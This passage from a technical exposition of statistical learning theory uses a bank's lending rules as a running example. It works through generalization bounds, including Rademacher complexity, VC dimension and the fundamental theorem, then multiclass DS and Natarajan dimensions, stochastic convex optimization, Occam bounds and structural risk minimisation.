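$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(f)-\hat R(f)\big)\Big]\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n,\qquad \mathrm{Rad}_n=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_i(f)\Big].$$

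Here ℓ<sub>i</sub>(f) is the loss of rule f on record i, and each σ<sub>i</sub> is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Rad<sub>n</sub>, the *Rademacher complexity* of the class of losses, measures how strongly the losses can correlate with random noise.

For yes-or-no rules, if a coin toss replaces every applicant's real outcome, 2Rad<sub>n</sub> equals 1 minus twice the average error of the rule in the class that fits the tosses best. If the class has only one rule, that rule errs on half the tosses on average, so the term is 0. If the class shatters the sample, some rule fits every toss, so the term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. If the best rule errs on 45% of the tosses, the term is 0.10. When the bank estimates the term from its own 10,000 records, *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* adds an allowance of 0.041 for chance at δ = 0.05, which makes the margin about 0.14.

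An estimate of this kind reflects the bank's actual applicants, whereas the growth function is calculated for the worst possible set of points. But the estimate requires finding the best fit to random labels, which is itself an ERM problem and is computationally hard for some classes. When the bank cannot compute the term, it can use the growth function instead, since 2Rad<sub>n</sub> is at most √(2 ln Π(n)/n).

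### How large is the margin?

Let the bank accept an applicant if a weighted sum of nine facts exceeds a cutoff. This class has VC dimension 10. The lecture slides by Tang (2026), in *Machine Learning*, state a typical textbook bound, which says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule f in the class,

$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+2\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(en/d)+2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 641 and the margin is 0.51. A rule that makes no errors on 10,000 records would be guaranteed only an error rate of at most 0.51, which is no better than a coin toss. Most of the margin comes from loose constants in the proof. For the same class and sample, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's own inequality, combined with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, gives 0.27, and the bound based on Rademacher complexity gives 0.14. To reduce the margin to 0.05, the bank would need about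 1.7 million records under the textbook formula, but fewer than 100,000 under the Rademacher bound.

The logarithm of n is also unnecessary. For a class of finite VC dimension, the covering number based on average distance grows only as a power of the inverse radius, so Dudley's entropy integral is finite and chaining removes the logarithm. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the number of records needed for a margin ε as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² up to constant factors, both for uniform convergence and for learning. The margin is therefore of order √(d/n) at a fixed failure probability. In the example √(d/n) is 0.032, a sixteenth of the textbook figure. The bank cannot use this figure as a certificate because it is only an order of magnitude, but the scaling shows that doubling the VC dimension requires twice as many records for the same margin.

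### Why no procedure can do without a restriction

A class is *learnable* in the distribution-free sense if some procedure can bring the excess risk below any chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of records that is the same for every distribution. This is also known as PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* says that for yes-or-no rules with the 0–1 loss, three conditions are equivalent:

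- the class has finite VC dimension;
- training errors converge to true risks uniformly over the class, at a rate that holds for every distribution;
- the class is learnable in the distribution-free sense.

The imaginary-sample proof shows that the first condition implies the second, and the second implies the third through ERM. We still need to show that no procedure can learn a class with infinite VC dimension.

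Suppose the class shatters a set of 200 applicants, and the bank's 100 records are random draws from that set. The bank has then seen at most half of the applicants, and the class contains a rule that fits the seen outcomes together with any possible outcomes for the rest. Averaged over all 2<sup>200</sup> possible sets of outcomes, any procedure errs on half of the applicants it has not seen, which is at least a quarter of the total. So for at least one set of outcomes its expected true risk is 25% or more, even though some rule in the class is right about everyone. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive from this their version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, in which the true risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters a set of 2n points for every n, so no number of records can guarantee a low true risk.

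Another construction shows that √(d/n) is the right order when the VC dimension is finite. Suppose there are ten equally common types of applicant, the class shatters them, and the bank has about 1,000 records of each. Applicants of each type repay with a probability of either 51% or 49%, and the bank must work out which. The share who repay among 1,000 records varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, so the bank will misjudge a type with probability about 0.26. Each misjudgement adds 2 percentage points to the excess risk on that type, so the average excess risk is about 0.5 percentage points. No procedure can do better on average over the possible ways of assigning the two repayment rates to the types. With four times as many records, rates of 50.5% and 49.5% would be just as hard to tell apart, so the unavoidable excess risk only halves. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*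 gives the general result that, for every procedure, there is a distribution on which the excess risk exceeds √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64.

The hard cases are those where even the best rule is often wrong. If some rule in the class is always right, the excess risk falls roughly as d/n instead, and some learners improve on ERM by a logarithmic factor.

The lower bounds apply to the true risk of the rule that the procedure returns, regardless of the theorem used to analyse it. A class of infinite VC dimension therefore remains unlearnable even if a rule-specific or selected-rule bound replaces the uniform bound. The bank could still certify a rule that it adopted without looking at the data, but it can promise to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class only if the class has finite VC dimension.

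One way to weaken the promise is to let the number of records needed depend on the rule with which the bank compares its choice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that it is then enough for the class to be a countable union of classes that each have finite VC dimension. For example, the rules that accept an applicant when some polynomial in one variable is positive have infinite VC dimension as a whole, but finite VC dimension for each degree. The bank can compete with all of them, but it needs more records to compete with rules of higher degree. Even this weaker promise is impossible for the class of every conceivable rule when there are infinitely many possible applicants.

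The other way is to stop requiring the guarantee to hold for every distribution. For a single distribution, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that training errors converge uniformly if and only if the average log<sub>2</sub> of the number of labellings on a random sample of n points, divided by n, tends to zero. This can happen even when the VC dimension is infinite. Rules that accept the applicants inside a convex polygon shatter any number of points on a circle, but the condition still holds for applicants spread evenly over a square, because they seldom lie on a circle. But to rely on this, the bank would have to know something about the distribution already.

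The equivalence also holds only for certain tasks. It can fail when a rule chooses among many labels instead of two.

### Which small class?

The fundamental theorem implies that the bank must restrict its class but doesn't specify how. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the true risk of ERM's choice into the lowest true risk in the class (the *approximation error*) and the excess over that minimum (the *estimation error*). Enlarging the class can reduce the approximation error but tends to increase the estimation error, which is the only one of the two that the VC dimension limits.

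Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland emphasise this point in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). Suppose we reverse the answer of every income-to-debt threshold rule for applicants whose surnames have an even number of letters. The new class is absurd, but it still has VC dimension 1. On any set of applicants, distinct labellings remain distinct after the reversal, so the number of labellings is unchanged and the class shatters the same sets. Every bound based on the growth function therefore gives the same margin. The same holds for any class and any fixed pattern of reversals, so the VC dimension cannot identify some rules as inherently simple.

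Similarly, adding one fixed function to every score function in a class leaves the class's Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the fixed function multiplied by random signs averages to zero. For weighted sums, the complexity depends on the radius of the set of allowed weights, so a unit ball of weight vectors has the same complexity wherever it is centred. The usual derivation produces a bound proportional to the greatest length of the weight vector, which seems to favour rules with small weights, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that this preference is an artefact of the derivation.

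The uniform bound holds even if the class is badly chosen. If about half of all applicants have surnames with an even number of letters, and surnames have nothing to do with repayment, every rule in the reversed class has a true risk of 50%. The bank will see training errors near 50% and can correctly conclude from the bound that the true risks are about as high. A small class protects the bank from being misled by its sample, but it may contain no rule worth adopting.

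Trying another class after looking at the data is an unsafe remedy. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions that map the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, using arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose a learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict the value at 0. The function f(x) = x fits and predicts 0, but f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits and predicts 9. The first belongs to the class of linear functions and the second to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, each of which has 361 members. The second class looks contrived because its leading terms came from a function built to fit the three observations, and a bound for a class chosen in that way would be invalid. But if someone had named both classes before seeing the data, the theory would give them the same margin.

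Counting does not help to choose between them either. There are 19<sup>16</sup> functions that agree with the three observations, and the same number of them take each of the 19 possible values at 0. A learner who gives all these functions equal weight therefore learns nothing about the value at 0.

The bank cannot justify simple thresholds only by their success in earlier lending problems, because inferring from past problems which class will suit the next one is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that people and machines often learn well, and conclude that some preference among rules has to come from outside the data. They propose favouring predictors that a short program can compute from the information already at hand. They prove that an idealised learner with this preference, which no computer can run exactly, does nearly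 as well as any predictor that does not already contain extra information about the data. This result applies to forecasts scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

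## Can a learner succeed where uniform convergence fails?

The fundamental theorem shows that, for yes-or-no rules, the classes that can be learned are exactly those with uniform convergence. A uniform bound may still take more records than the best learner needs, but by at most a logarithmic factor. For other kinds of decision, a learner can succeed even when no finite number of records is enough for a uniform bound.

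### Yes-or-no rules: a logarithm

When even the best rule in the class makes errors, requiring a bound to hold for every rule loosens it by only a constant factor, because no learner can guarantee an excess risk of smaller order than √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n the number of records. The difference can be larger in the *realizable* case, where some rule in the class is always right. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) quotes bounds for this case. To reach an excess risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the best learner needs about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε records, but an ERM may need about (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

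Suppose applicants come in 2,000 equally common types, and everybody repays. The class contains every rule that rejects at most ten types, so its VC dimension is 10. The bank has 10,000 records, an average of five per type, but by chance about 13 types have no record. A rule that rejects ten of those types fits every record, so ERM may return it, and its true risk is 10/2,000, or 0.5%. Rejecting only the types that the bank has seen default is also a form of ERM, but its true risk averages at most 0.04% for any distribution under which some rule in the class is always right.

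Choosing carefully among the rules that fit is not always enough. Suppose there are ten further types who would default but never apply, and the class contains only rules that reject exactly ten types. About 23 types now have no record, and the bank cannot tell from the data which ten are bad. Whichever rule it picks from the class, it will reject nearly six good types on average, for a true risk of 0.29%. It could avoid this by accepting every type without a record, but no rule in the class does that. The bank would need an *improper* learner, which may return a rule from outside the class.

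Steve Hanneke found an improper learner in 2016 that removes the logarithm for every class of finite VC dimension. It trains many ERM rules on overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. His proof still relies on uniform convergence for the individual rules. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, reach the same rate without it.

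### Predicting the applicant left out

Their method starts from a simpler task, in which the learner predicts the hidden outcome of one of n applicants from the other n − 1. The analysis uses the *one-inclusion graph*, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in the 1980s. This graph has a point for every labelling that the class can produce on the n applicants, and an edge joins two points if their labellings differ on exactly one applicant.

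If the known outcomes do not determine the hidden one, exactly two labellings fit them, and an edge joins these two. The learner predicts by choosing one of them, so we can describe it by drawing an arrow along each edge towards the labelling it would choose. If we hide each applicant's outcome in turn, the learner makes one error for every arrow that leads away from the true labelling.

For income-to-debt thresholds, the n + 1 labellings form a chain. If every arrow points towards the labelling that accepts more applicants, at most one arrow leaves each labelling, so the learner misclassifies at most one of the n hidden applicants. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that for a class of VC dimension d, the arrows can always be directed so that at most d leave each labelling.

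A new applicant and the n applicants on record are n + 1 independent draws, so predicting the new one is equivalent to hiding one of the n + 1 at random and predicting it from the rest. The learner's true risk, averaged over samples, is therefore at most d/(n + 1). With d = 10 and 10,000 records, this bound is about 0.1%. The argument uses neither a union bound nor a cover.

An average over samples is weaker than a bound with a small failure probability, and some arrangements of the arrows do well on average but badly on too many samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues solve this by training one predictor on the first t records for each t from n/4 to n − 1. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average true risk of these predictors is at most 4.82(d + ln(2/δ))/n. The predictors then vote. The majority errs on an applicant only if at least half of the predictors do, so its true risk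 is at most twice the average:

$$R\;\le\;9.64\,\frac{d+\ln(2/\delta)}{n}.$$

Leaving out the predictors trained on few records removes the logarithm. A predictor trained on t records errs with probability about d/t. These probabilities add up to about d ln n over all t, but only to about d ln 4 over t from n/4 to n.

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.3%. The imaginary-sample proof, adapted to rules with no training errors, gives about 2.6% for any ERM, so removing the logarithm only halves the error bound at this sample size.

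### Scores that rise with income

Bounds based on covering numbers can be looser than necessary by much more than a logarithmic factor. Suppose the bank again forecasts the share of the loan repaid, and the true share never falls as the income-to-debt ratio rises. The class contains all monotone score functions, so one of them is always exactly right. Aden-Ali and colleagues show that the metric entropy of this class grows like 1/ε, which leads to a bound of order 1/√n for ERM. Their own method gives a bound of order 1/n. With 10,000 records, ignoring constants, the first bound is 1% and the second is 0.01%.

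The two bounds measure the richness of the class differently. The covering bound depends on how many applicants' scores the class can place γ above or below a cutoff, in any combination, when each applicant can have a different cutoff. For monotone functions, this number is about 1/γ, because the cutoffs can rise in steps from one applicant to the next. The leave-one-out bound requires the same cutoff for all applicants, which limits the number to at most two.

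For increasing functions, the slower rate comes from the covering proof, not from ERM. Suppose we hide one of n + 1 applicants and fit the others exactly. The forecast and the truth for the hidden applicant both lie between the shares repaid by the two neighbours in the ordering, so the error is at most the difference between those shares. If we hide each applicant in turn, these differences add up to at most 2, because the shares rise from 0 to 1 only once and each step between neighbours is counted at most twice. Every ERM therefore has a true risk of at most 2/(n + 1) on average.

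### A blacklist that reveals itself

With more than two possible answers, ERMs themselves can differ enormously. In a lending version of a class that Daniely and colleagues constructed, each rule has a blacklist of applicant types. The rule answers "accept" if an applicant's type is not on the list, and answers with the entire list if it is. With 1,000 types there are about 2<sup>1000</sup> possible answers.

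One blacklisted applicant in the sample reveals the whole rule. If there is none, a sensible bank adopts the empty list. The true risk of the bank's rule then exceeds ε only if the real list covers more than a share ε of applicants and none of the n applicants on record is on it. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For a true risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, 59 records are enough, regardless of the number of applicant types.

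Another bank also uses ERM, but when nobody in the sample is on a list, it blacklists every type it has not seen. Suppose the real list is empty and the 1,000 types are equally common. After 59 records, this bank blacklists at least 941 types, so its true risk is at least 94% even though its training error is 0. If there are infinitely many types, for any number of records there is a distribution on which the bank is almost always wrong. Uniform convergence therefore fails completely for this class, although 59 records are enough to learn it.

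Daniely and colleagues also show that when the number of labels k is finite, the worst ERM needs at most about ln k times as many records as the best learner, with a further factor of ln(1/ε) in the realizable case. For 1,000 labels, ln k is about 7.

In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) used the same construction to show that even choosing well among ERMs may not help. Suppose every blacklist in the class must contain exactly half of the 1,000 types, and the sample comes only from the 500 types not on the real list. After 59 records, the bank knows at most 59 types that are not on that list. Any list of 500 it chooses will wrongly include nearly half of the types that actually apply, giving a true risk of about 47%. Accepting everyone would be right every time, but the empty list is outside the class. With infinitely many types, such a class is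 learnable only by an improper learner.

### Which dimension replaces the VC dimension?

The *Natarajan dimension* is the most direct extension of the VC dimension to many labels. It is the size of the largest set of points for which we can pick two different labels at each point and the class produces every way of choosing between the two across the set. If the number of labels is finite, a class is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite. Daniely and colleagues conjectured that it also determines the number of records needed in general.

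That turned out to be wrong. The *DS dimension*, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz introduced in 2014, imposes a weaker condition. It is the size of the largest set of points on which the class produces a finite collection of labellings such that, for every labelling in the collection and every point, another labelling in the collection differs only at that point. With two labels, the collection must then contain every labelling, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

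The DS and Natarajan dimensions can differ with as few as three labels. Suppose a class has six rules, which label two applicants (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1). Learning either applicant's label always leaves two possibilities for the other, so the DS dimension is 2. But if we pick any two labels for each applicant, the class never contains all four combinations, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the difference can be arbitrarily large, and that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, even with infinitely many labels. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) recounts both results.

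Their proof needed a number of records that grew with the DS dimension to the power 1.5. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, reduced this to the optimal first power. In the realizable case, the best learner needs of the order of

$$\frac{D+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

records, where D is the DS dimension. The learner is the vote over one-inclusion predictors that Aden-Ali and colleagues devised, with the same constant of 9.64. With D = 10 and 10,000 records, its true risk is again at most 1.3%, however many labels there are.

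The missing step was a proof that the one-inclusion graph is sparse enough for few arrows to leave each labelling. With many labels, an edge joins a whole group of labellings that agree on all points but one. Let W be a finite set of labellings on n points, with the labels written as numbers. The real-valued functions on W form a vector space of dimension |W|. Earlier in 2026, Hanneke and colleagues showed that products of powers of the labels, with each product involving at most D points, span this space. Pabbaraju chooses |W| of these products as a basis and counts how many involve each point.

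For a point i, let N<sub>i</sub> be the number of groups of labellings that agree everywhere except possibly at i. A product that does not involve i is constant on each group, so at most N<sub>i</sub> products in the basis can leave i out, and at least |W| − N<sub>i</sub> involve it. Since each product involves at most D points, adding over all points gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|W|-N_i\big)\;\le\;D\,|W|.$$

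The left side divided by |W| is the density of the graph, so the density is at most D. This proves the conjecture Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz made in 2014.

If no rule in the class is always right, both dimensions matter. The best learner then needs about

$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon}+\frac{d_N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

records up to logarithmic factors, where d<sub>N</sub> is the Natarajan dimension. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* established the two-part form, and Pabbaraju's result fixed the first term. In the proof, the learner first reduces the possible labels for each case to a short menu and then chooses from the menu. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) attributes the cost of getting the correct label onto the menu to the DS dimension and the cost of choosing among the labels there to the Natarajan dimension. With D = 1,000 and d<sub>N</sub>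 = 10, the two costs are equal at an excess risk of 1%, and below that the choice costs more.

All of this assumes that each case has one correct answer. When cases can have several correct answers and there are countably many labels, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) replaces the natural extension of the DS dimension with the packed dimension.

### Ten applicants and 5,000 questions

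The widest gap comes from a problem without labels. The bank sends out a questionnaire with d questions and wants one profile h, a vector of d numbers, that summarises its applicants. Both h and each applicant's vector of answers x have length at most 1. Each applicant tosses a coin for every question and answers only if it comes up heads. The loss is the distance between h and x over the questions that the applicant answered:

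$$\ell(h;x,\alpha)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\alpha_i\,(h_i-x_i)^2},$$

where α<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an answered question and 0 otherwise. This loss is *convex* in h, meaning that halfway between two profiles it is never higher than the average of their losses. It is also 1-Lipschitz. Problems of this kind make up *stochastic convex optimization*, and the example comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*.

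Suppose that everyone's answer to every question is 0, so the best profile is h = 0, with a true risk of 0. The bank has ten records and 5,000 questions. The probability that all ten applicants skip a given question is 2<sup>−10</sup>, or 1/1,024. The probability that they skip at least one of the 5,000 is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{5000}\approx 0.992.$$

Let j be a question that everyone in the ten records skipped, and consider the profile with a 1 at question j and 0 everywhere else. This profile fits all ten records perfectly. A new applicant answers question j with probability ½, and the loss is then 1, so the profile's true risk is ½. A uniform bound must therefore have a margin of at least ½ to cover it. More records help only if the questionnaire stays short, because with n records and 2<sup>n</sup> questions, such a profile exists with probability above 0.63. With infinitely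 many questions, some question goes unanswered however many records the bank has.

The profile 0 also has no training error, so an ERM could return it by luck. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the small term 0.01 Σ 2<sup>−i</sup>(h<sub>i</sub> − 1)² to the loss. On a question that nobody answered, only this term depends on h<sub>i</sub>, and it is smallest when h<sub>i</sub> = 1. Without the limit on length, the minimiser would therefore have length at least 1, so with the limit, the unique minimiser has length exactly 1. The distance in the loss is then at most 1, so it is at least its own square, which averages ½. The only profile that ERM can return therefore has a true risk of at least ½, while the profile 0 has a true risk of at most 0.01.

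Yet the problem is learnable. A *regularised* learner minimises the training error plus a penalty (λ/2)‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the length of h. With a suitable λ, replacing one record barely changes the profile the learner returns, so its excess risk is of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions.

Uniform convergence still fails with the penalty, which adds the same amount to a profile's true risk as to its training error and so leaves the gap of ½ at question j. The bank could not get the same result by allowing only profiles below a certain length, because no limit chosen in advance suits every case. As records accumulate, the limit would have to shrink to zero if everyone's answers are 0, but grow to 1 if everyone's answer to the first question is 1.

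### Three sample sizes

The masks make ERM fail only when the number of dimensions is exponential in the number of records. Feldman's (2016) *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* gives a construction that needs only six dimensions per record. In d dimensions there are at least 2<sup>d/6</sup> directions that are at least 60 degrees apart from one another. Each case contains a random half of them. The loss of h is ½ or the largest component of h along any direction in that case, whichever is greater. With ten records and 60 dimensions, there are 1,024 directions, and with probability about 0.63 at least one of them appears in no record. The unit vector in such a direction has a training error of ½, the lowest possible, but a true risk of ¾.

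The table gives the number of records needed to reach accuracy ε with convex 1-Lipschitz losses and decisions of length at most 1. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the numerical columns use ε = 0.05.

| Requirement | Records | d = 10 | d = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 4,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Any ERM succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 600 | 100,400 |
| Best learner succeeds | 1/ε² | 400 | 400 |

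Covering numbers give the upper bound for uniform convergence, and Feldman proved that no smaller order is possible and that some ERMs need at least d/ε + 1/ε² records. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this many records is enough for every ERM. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) notes that several procedures achieve the rate in the last row, including stochastic gradient descent, a stable version of gradient descent and regularised ERM. The table compares only rates. With the explicit constants in the theorem of Carmon and colleagues, guaranteeing an excess risk of 0.05 in 5,000 dimensions takes about 150 million records.

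ERM needs fewer records than uniform convergence because it fails less easily. Uniform convergence fails as soon as any decision looks ε better than it is, even one that ERM would never return. ERM fails only if a bad decision looks about as good as the best one. Carmon and colleagues compare this to testing coins. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε from one with probability ½ − ε, but only about 1/ε to distinguish probabilities of ε and 2ε.

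Carmon and colleagues use convexity to make it easier to test which decisions are close to the best. They take the loss of a decision, subtract the loss of the best decision h*, and then subtract the linear approximation to that difference at h*. The remainder is never negative, because a convex function lies above its tangents. If the remainder averages 2ε over the distribution, its average on a sample of n records falls below ε with a probability of only about e<sup>−cεn</sup>, for some constant c. A union bound over a cover of (1/ε)<sup>d</sup> decisions then takes about d/ε records. Controlling the linear part takes about 1/ε² records in any dimension. The proof still uses a cover and a union bound, but applies them to a quantity that fluctuates less than the generalisation gap.

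An ERM that returned 0 would succeed in Feldman's construction, so it remained open whether every ERM can fail when the dimension is only proportional to the number of records. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that every ERM can. Their problem has 6n dimensions for n records. Its minimiser is unique, and with probability at least ½ the minimiser's excess risk exceeds a constant that does not depend on n. The same holds for every decision whose training error is within about n<sup>−3/2</sup> of the minimum. A regularised learner succeeds on the same problem by keeping its training error about n<sup>−1/2</sup> above the minimum. With 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, these two gaps are a millionth and a hundredth. Gradient descent also fails on such problems if it runs long enough to bring its training error within the smaller gap.

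### What opens the gap

In each of these failures, a bad decision looks as good as the best one because the sample happens to contain no record showing that it is bad. But the same problem occurs with yes-or-no rules on a shattered set, where no learner has a safe answer for the applicants it has not seen.

A learner can succeed where uniform convergence fails when there is a safe answer that the training error does not single out. In the blacklist problem, the safe answer is to accept, because if the list covered many applicants, one of them would probably have appeared in the sample. In the questionnaire, the safe answer is to leave unanswered questions at 0. An applicant's answers have total length at most 1, so they can be large on only a few questions, and the coin tosses seldom hide those few from every record. The bad ERM, however, picks its question after the coin tosses have determined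 which ones are hidden.

A large number of dimensions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that uniform convergence holds in any dimension if the loss depends on the decision only through a weighted sum, as with the bank's ten-weight score, and the weights and the facts about each applicant have bounded length. Conversely, Feldman shows that ERM can fail in just two dimensions, with any number of records, if convex losses between 0 and 1 may be arbitrarily steep. His construction places many directions around a circle and gives each its own narrow spike in the loss, so the spikes that appear in a sample give no information about one that is missing. Other learners solve the same problem with about 1/ε² records.

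A gap can also arise for a trivial reason. If a class, however complex, gains one decision that has a lower loss than all the others in every possible case, ERM will always choose it, even if the others' training errors are poor estimates of their true risks. Vladimir Vapnik excluded such cases by requiring ERM to remain consistent after all decisions with a true risk below any given level are removed. He proved that this stricter requirement is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence. The questionnaire has no such dominant profile, because the best profile depends on the applicants' answers. With the penalty included in the loss, ERM learns the questionnaire problem but does not meet Vapnik's requirement, because once the good profiles are removed, it chooses one that is large on a question nobody answered.

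## Can each decision have its own margin of error?

A rule-specific bound holds for all rules at once, like a uniform bound, but its margin varies from rule to rule. The simplest one comes from making one change to the union bound.

### Unequal shares of the failure probability

For a list of N rules, the union bound allows each rule a failure probability of δ/N, but the proof works equally well with unequal shares. Before opening the records, the bank gives each rule f a weight π(f), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. It then allows rule f a failure probability of π(f)δ, and these shares add up to at most δ. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, a rule's true risk exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Setting this equal to π(f)δ gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule f at once,

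$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The weights are called the *prior*. The bound holds for any weights the bank fixes before seeing the data, even if they don't reflect anyone's beliefs about which rule is best. The bank can, for example, write each rule in a binary code and give a rule that takes k bits a weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>. If no rule's code is the beginning of another's, these weights add up to at most 1, and the margin for a k-bit rule is √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n). With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.029 for a 20-bit rule and 0.19 for a 1,000-bit rule.

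With equal weights, the bound reduces to the ordinary union bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. On the vendor's list of 1,000 rules, equal weights give every rule a margin of 0.022. Suppose the bank instead gives the first rule a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The first rule's margin is then 0.014 and the last one's is 0.19. Only the first nine rules have smaller margins than they had with equal weights, and the other 991 have larger ones. No prior can reduce the margin for all 1,000 rules, because at least one rule must have a weight of 1/1,000 or less.

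Giving rules unequal weights is useful when the bank has some idea which ones might be good. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) gives a prior that favours rules with few non-zero weights. Suppose the bank knows 1,000 facts about each applicant and stores each fact's weight in the score in 8 bits. Drawing a rule from the prior means choosing how many facts to use, with every number from 1 to 1,000 equally likely, and then choosing the facts and their weights at random.

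| Facts used | Margin with this prior | Margin with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

If the bank chooses a rule that uses five facts, the margin is about a ninth of the uniform one, but equal weights would have given a smaller margin if the best rule needs all 1,000 facts.

John Langford proved that the Occam bound cannot be improved without extra information, according to *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025). One kind of extra information is how much the rules' errors overlap. If the vendor's 1,000 rules are all copies of one rule, the Occam bound still counts each copy as a separate rule.

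### Structural risk minimisation

The bank can also give weights to whole classes. *Structural risk minimisation* (SRM) starts from a sequence of classes, each with a finite VC dimension, and gives class j a weight w<sub>j</sub>. The uniform bound for class j may then fail with probability at most w<sub>j</sub>δ. Every rule gets the margin of its class, and SRM returns the rule with the lowest sum of training error and margin.

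Suppose each rule accepts an applicant when a polynomial in the income-to-debt ratio is positive. The rules of degree p have VC dimension p + 1. Degree p gets weight 1/(p(p + 1)), so the weights add up to 1. The table shows training error plus margin for three degrees, using the bound based on Rademacher complexity and the growth function. The training errors are invented and are the same for both sample sizes.

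| Degree | Lowest training error | Sum at 10,000 records | Sum at 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 15% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| 9 | 13% | 27.5% | 18.1% |

With 10,000 records SRM picks the cubic, and with 100,000 the margins are small enough for it to pick degree 9. ERM over all degrees would keep raising the degree as long as the training error fell. The weights add little to the margins here. For degree 9, the weight of 1/90 raises the margin from 0.138 to 0.145, and the rest of the margin comes from the VC dimension.

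SRM also gives a learning guarantee. Let g be any fixed rule in any of the classes. SRM chooses the rule with the lowest sum of training error and margin, so the true risk of its choice is at most g's training error plus g's margin. Because g is fixed, its training error is close to its true risk by Hoeffding's inequality. The true risk of SRM's choice can therefore exceed g's by little more than g's margin, so the number of records needed to make this excess small depends on g.

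### A learner without weights

SRM works badly when the only good class has a tiny weight. Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, propose a learner that needs no weights. They count two classes as the same on a sample if both produce the same labellings on it and on each of its subsets. Let τ(n) be the largest number of classes that n points can tell apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's true risk is at most

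$$\min_{j}\left\{\text{lowest true risk in class } j+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(d_j+\ln\tau(2n))\ln^2 n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)\right\},$$

where d<sub>j</sub> is the VC dimension of class j. The term ln τ(2n) takes the place of SRM's ln(1/w<sub>j</sub>) and is the same for every class.

The learner trains a predictor for every class on each subset of the sample and tests it on the remaining records. Each predictor is a majority vote over predictors based on the one-inclusion graph. The learner then returns the predictor that best combines low error on the remaining records with a small training subset. A class that is simple on the actual applicants needs only a small subset, even if its VC dimension is large or infinite. Pour and Ben-David prove a second version of the guarantee in which the complexity of each class on the actual distribution replaces d<sub>j</sub>. Both versions cover only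 the predictor that the learner returns.

Suppose the bank has a hierarchy of groups of applicants, from countries down to individual households, and believes that people in the same group repay alike, but does not know which level is right. Each level gives a class of rules. Moving up a level changes how the sample is grouped only if it merges two groups that both contain recorded applicants, so at most n levels group n records differently. With 10,000 records, ln τ(2n) is therefore at most ln 20,000, or about 9.9, whichever level is right.

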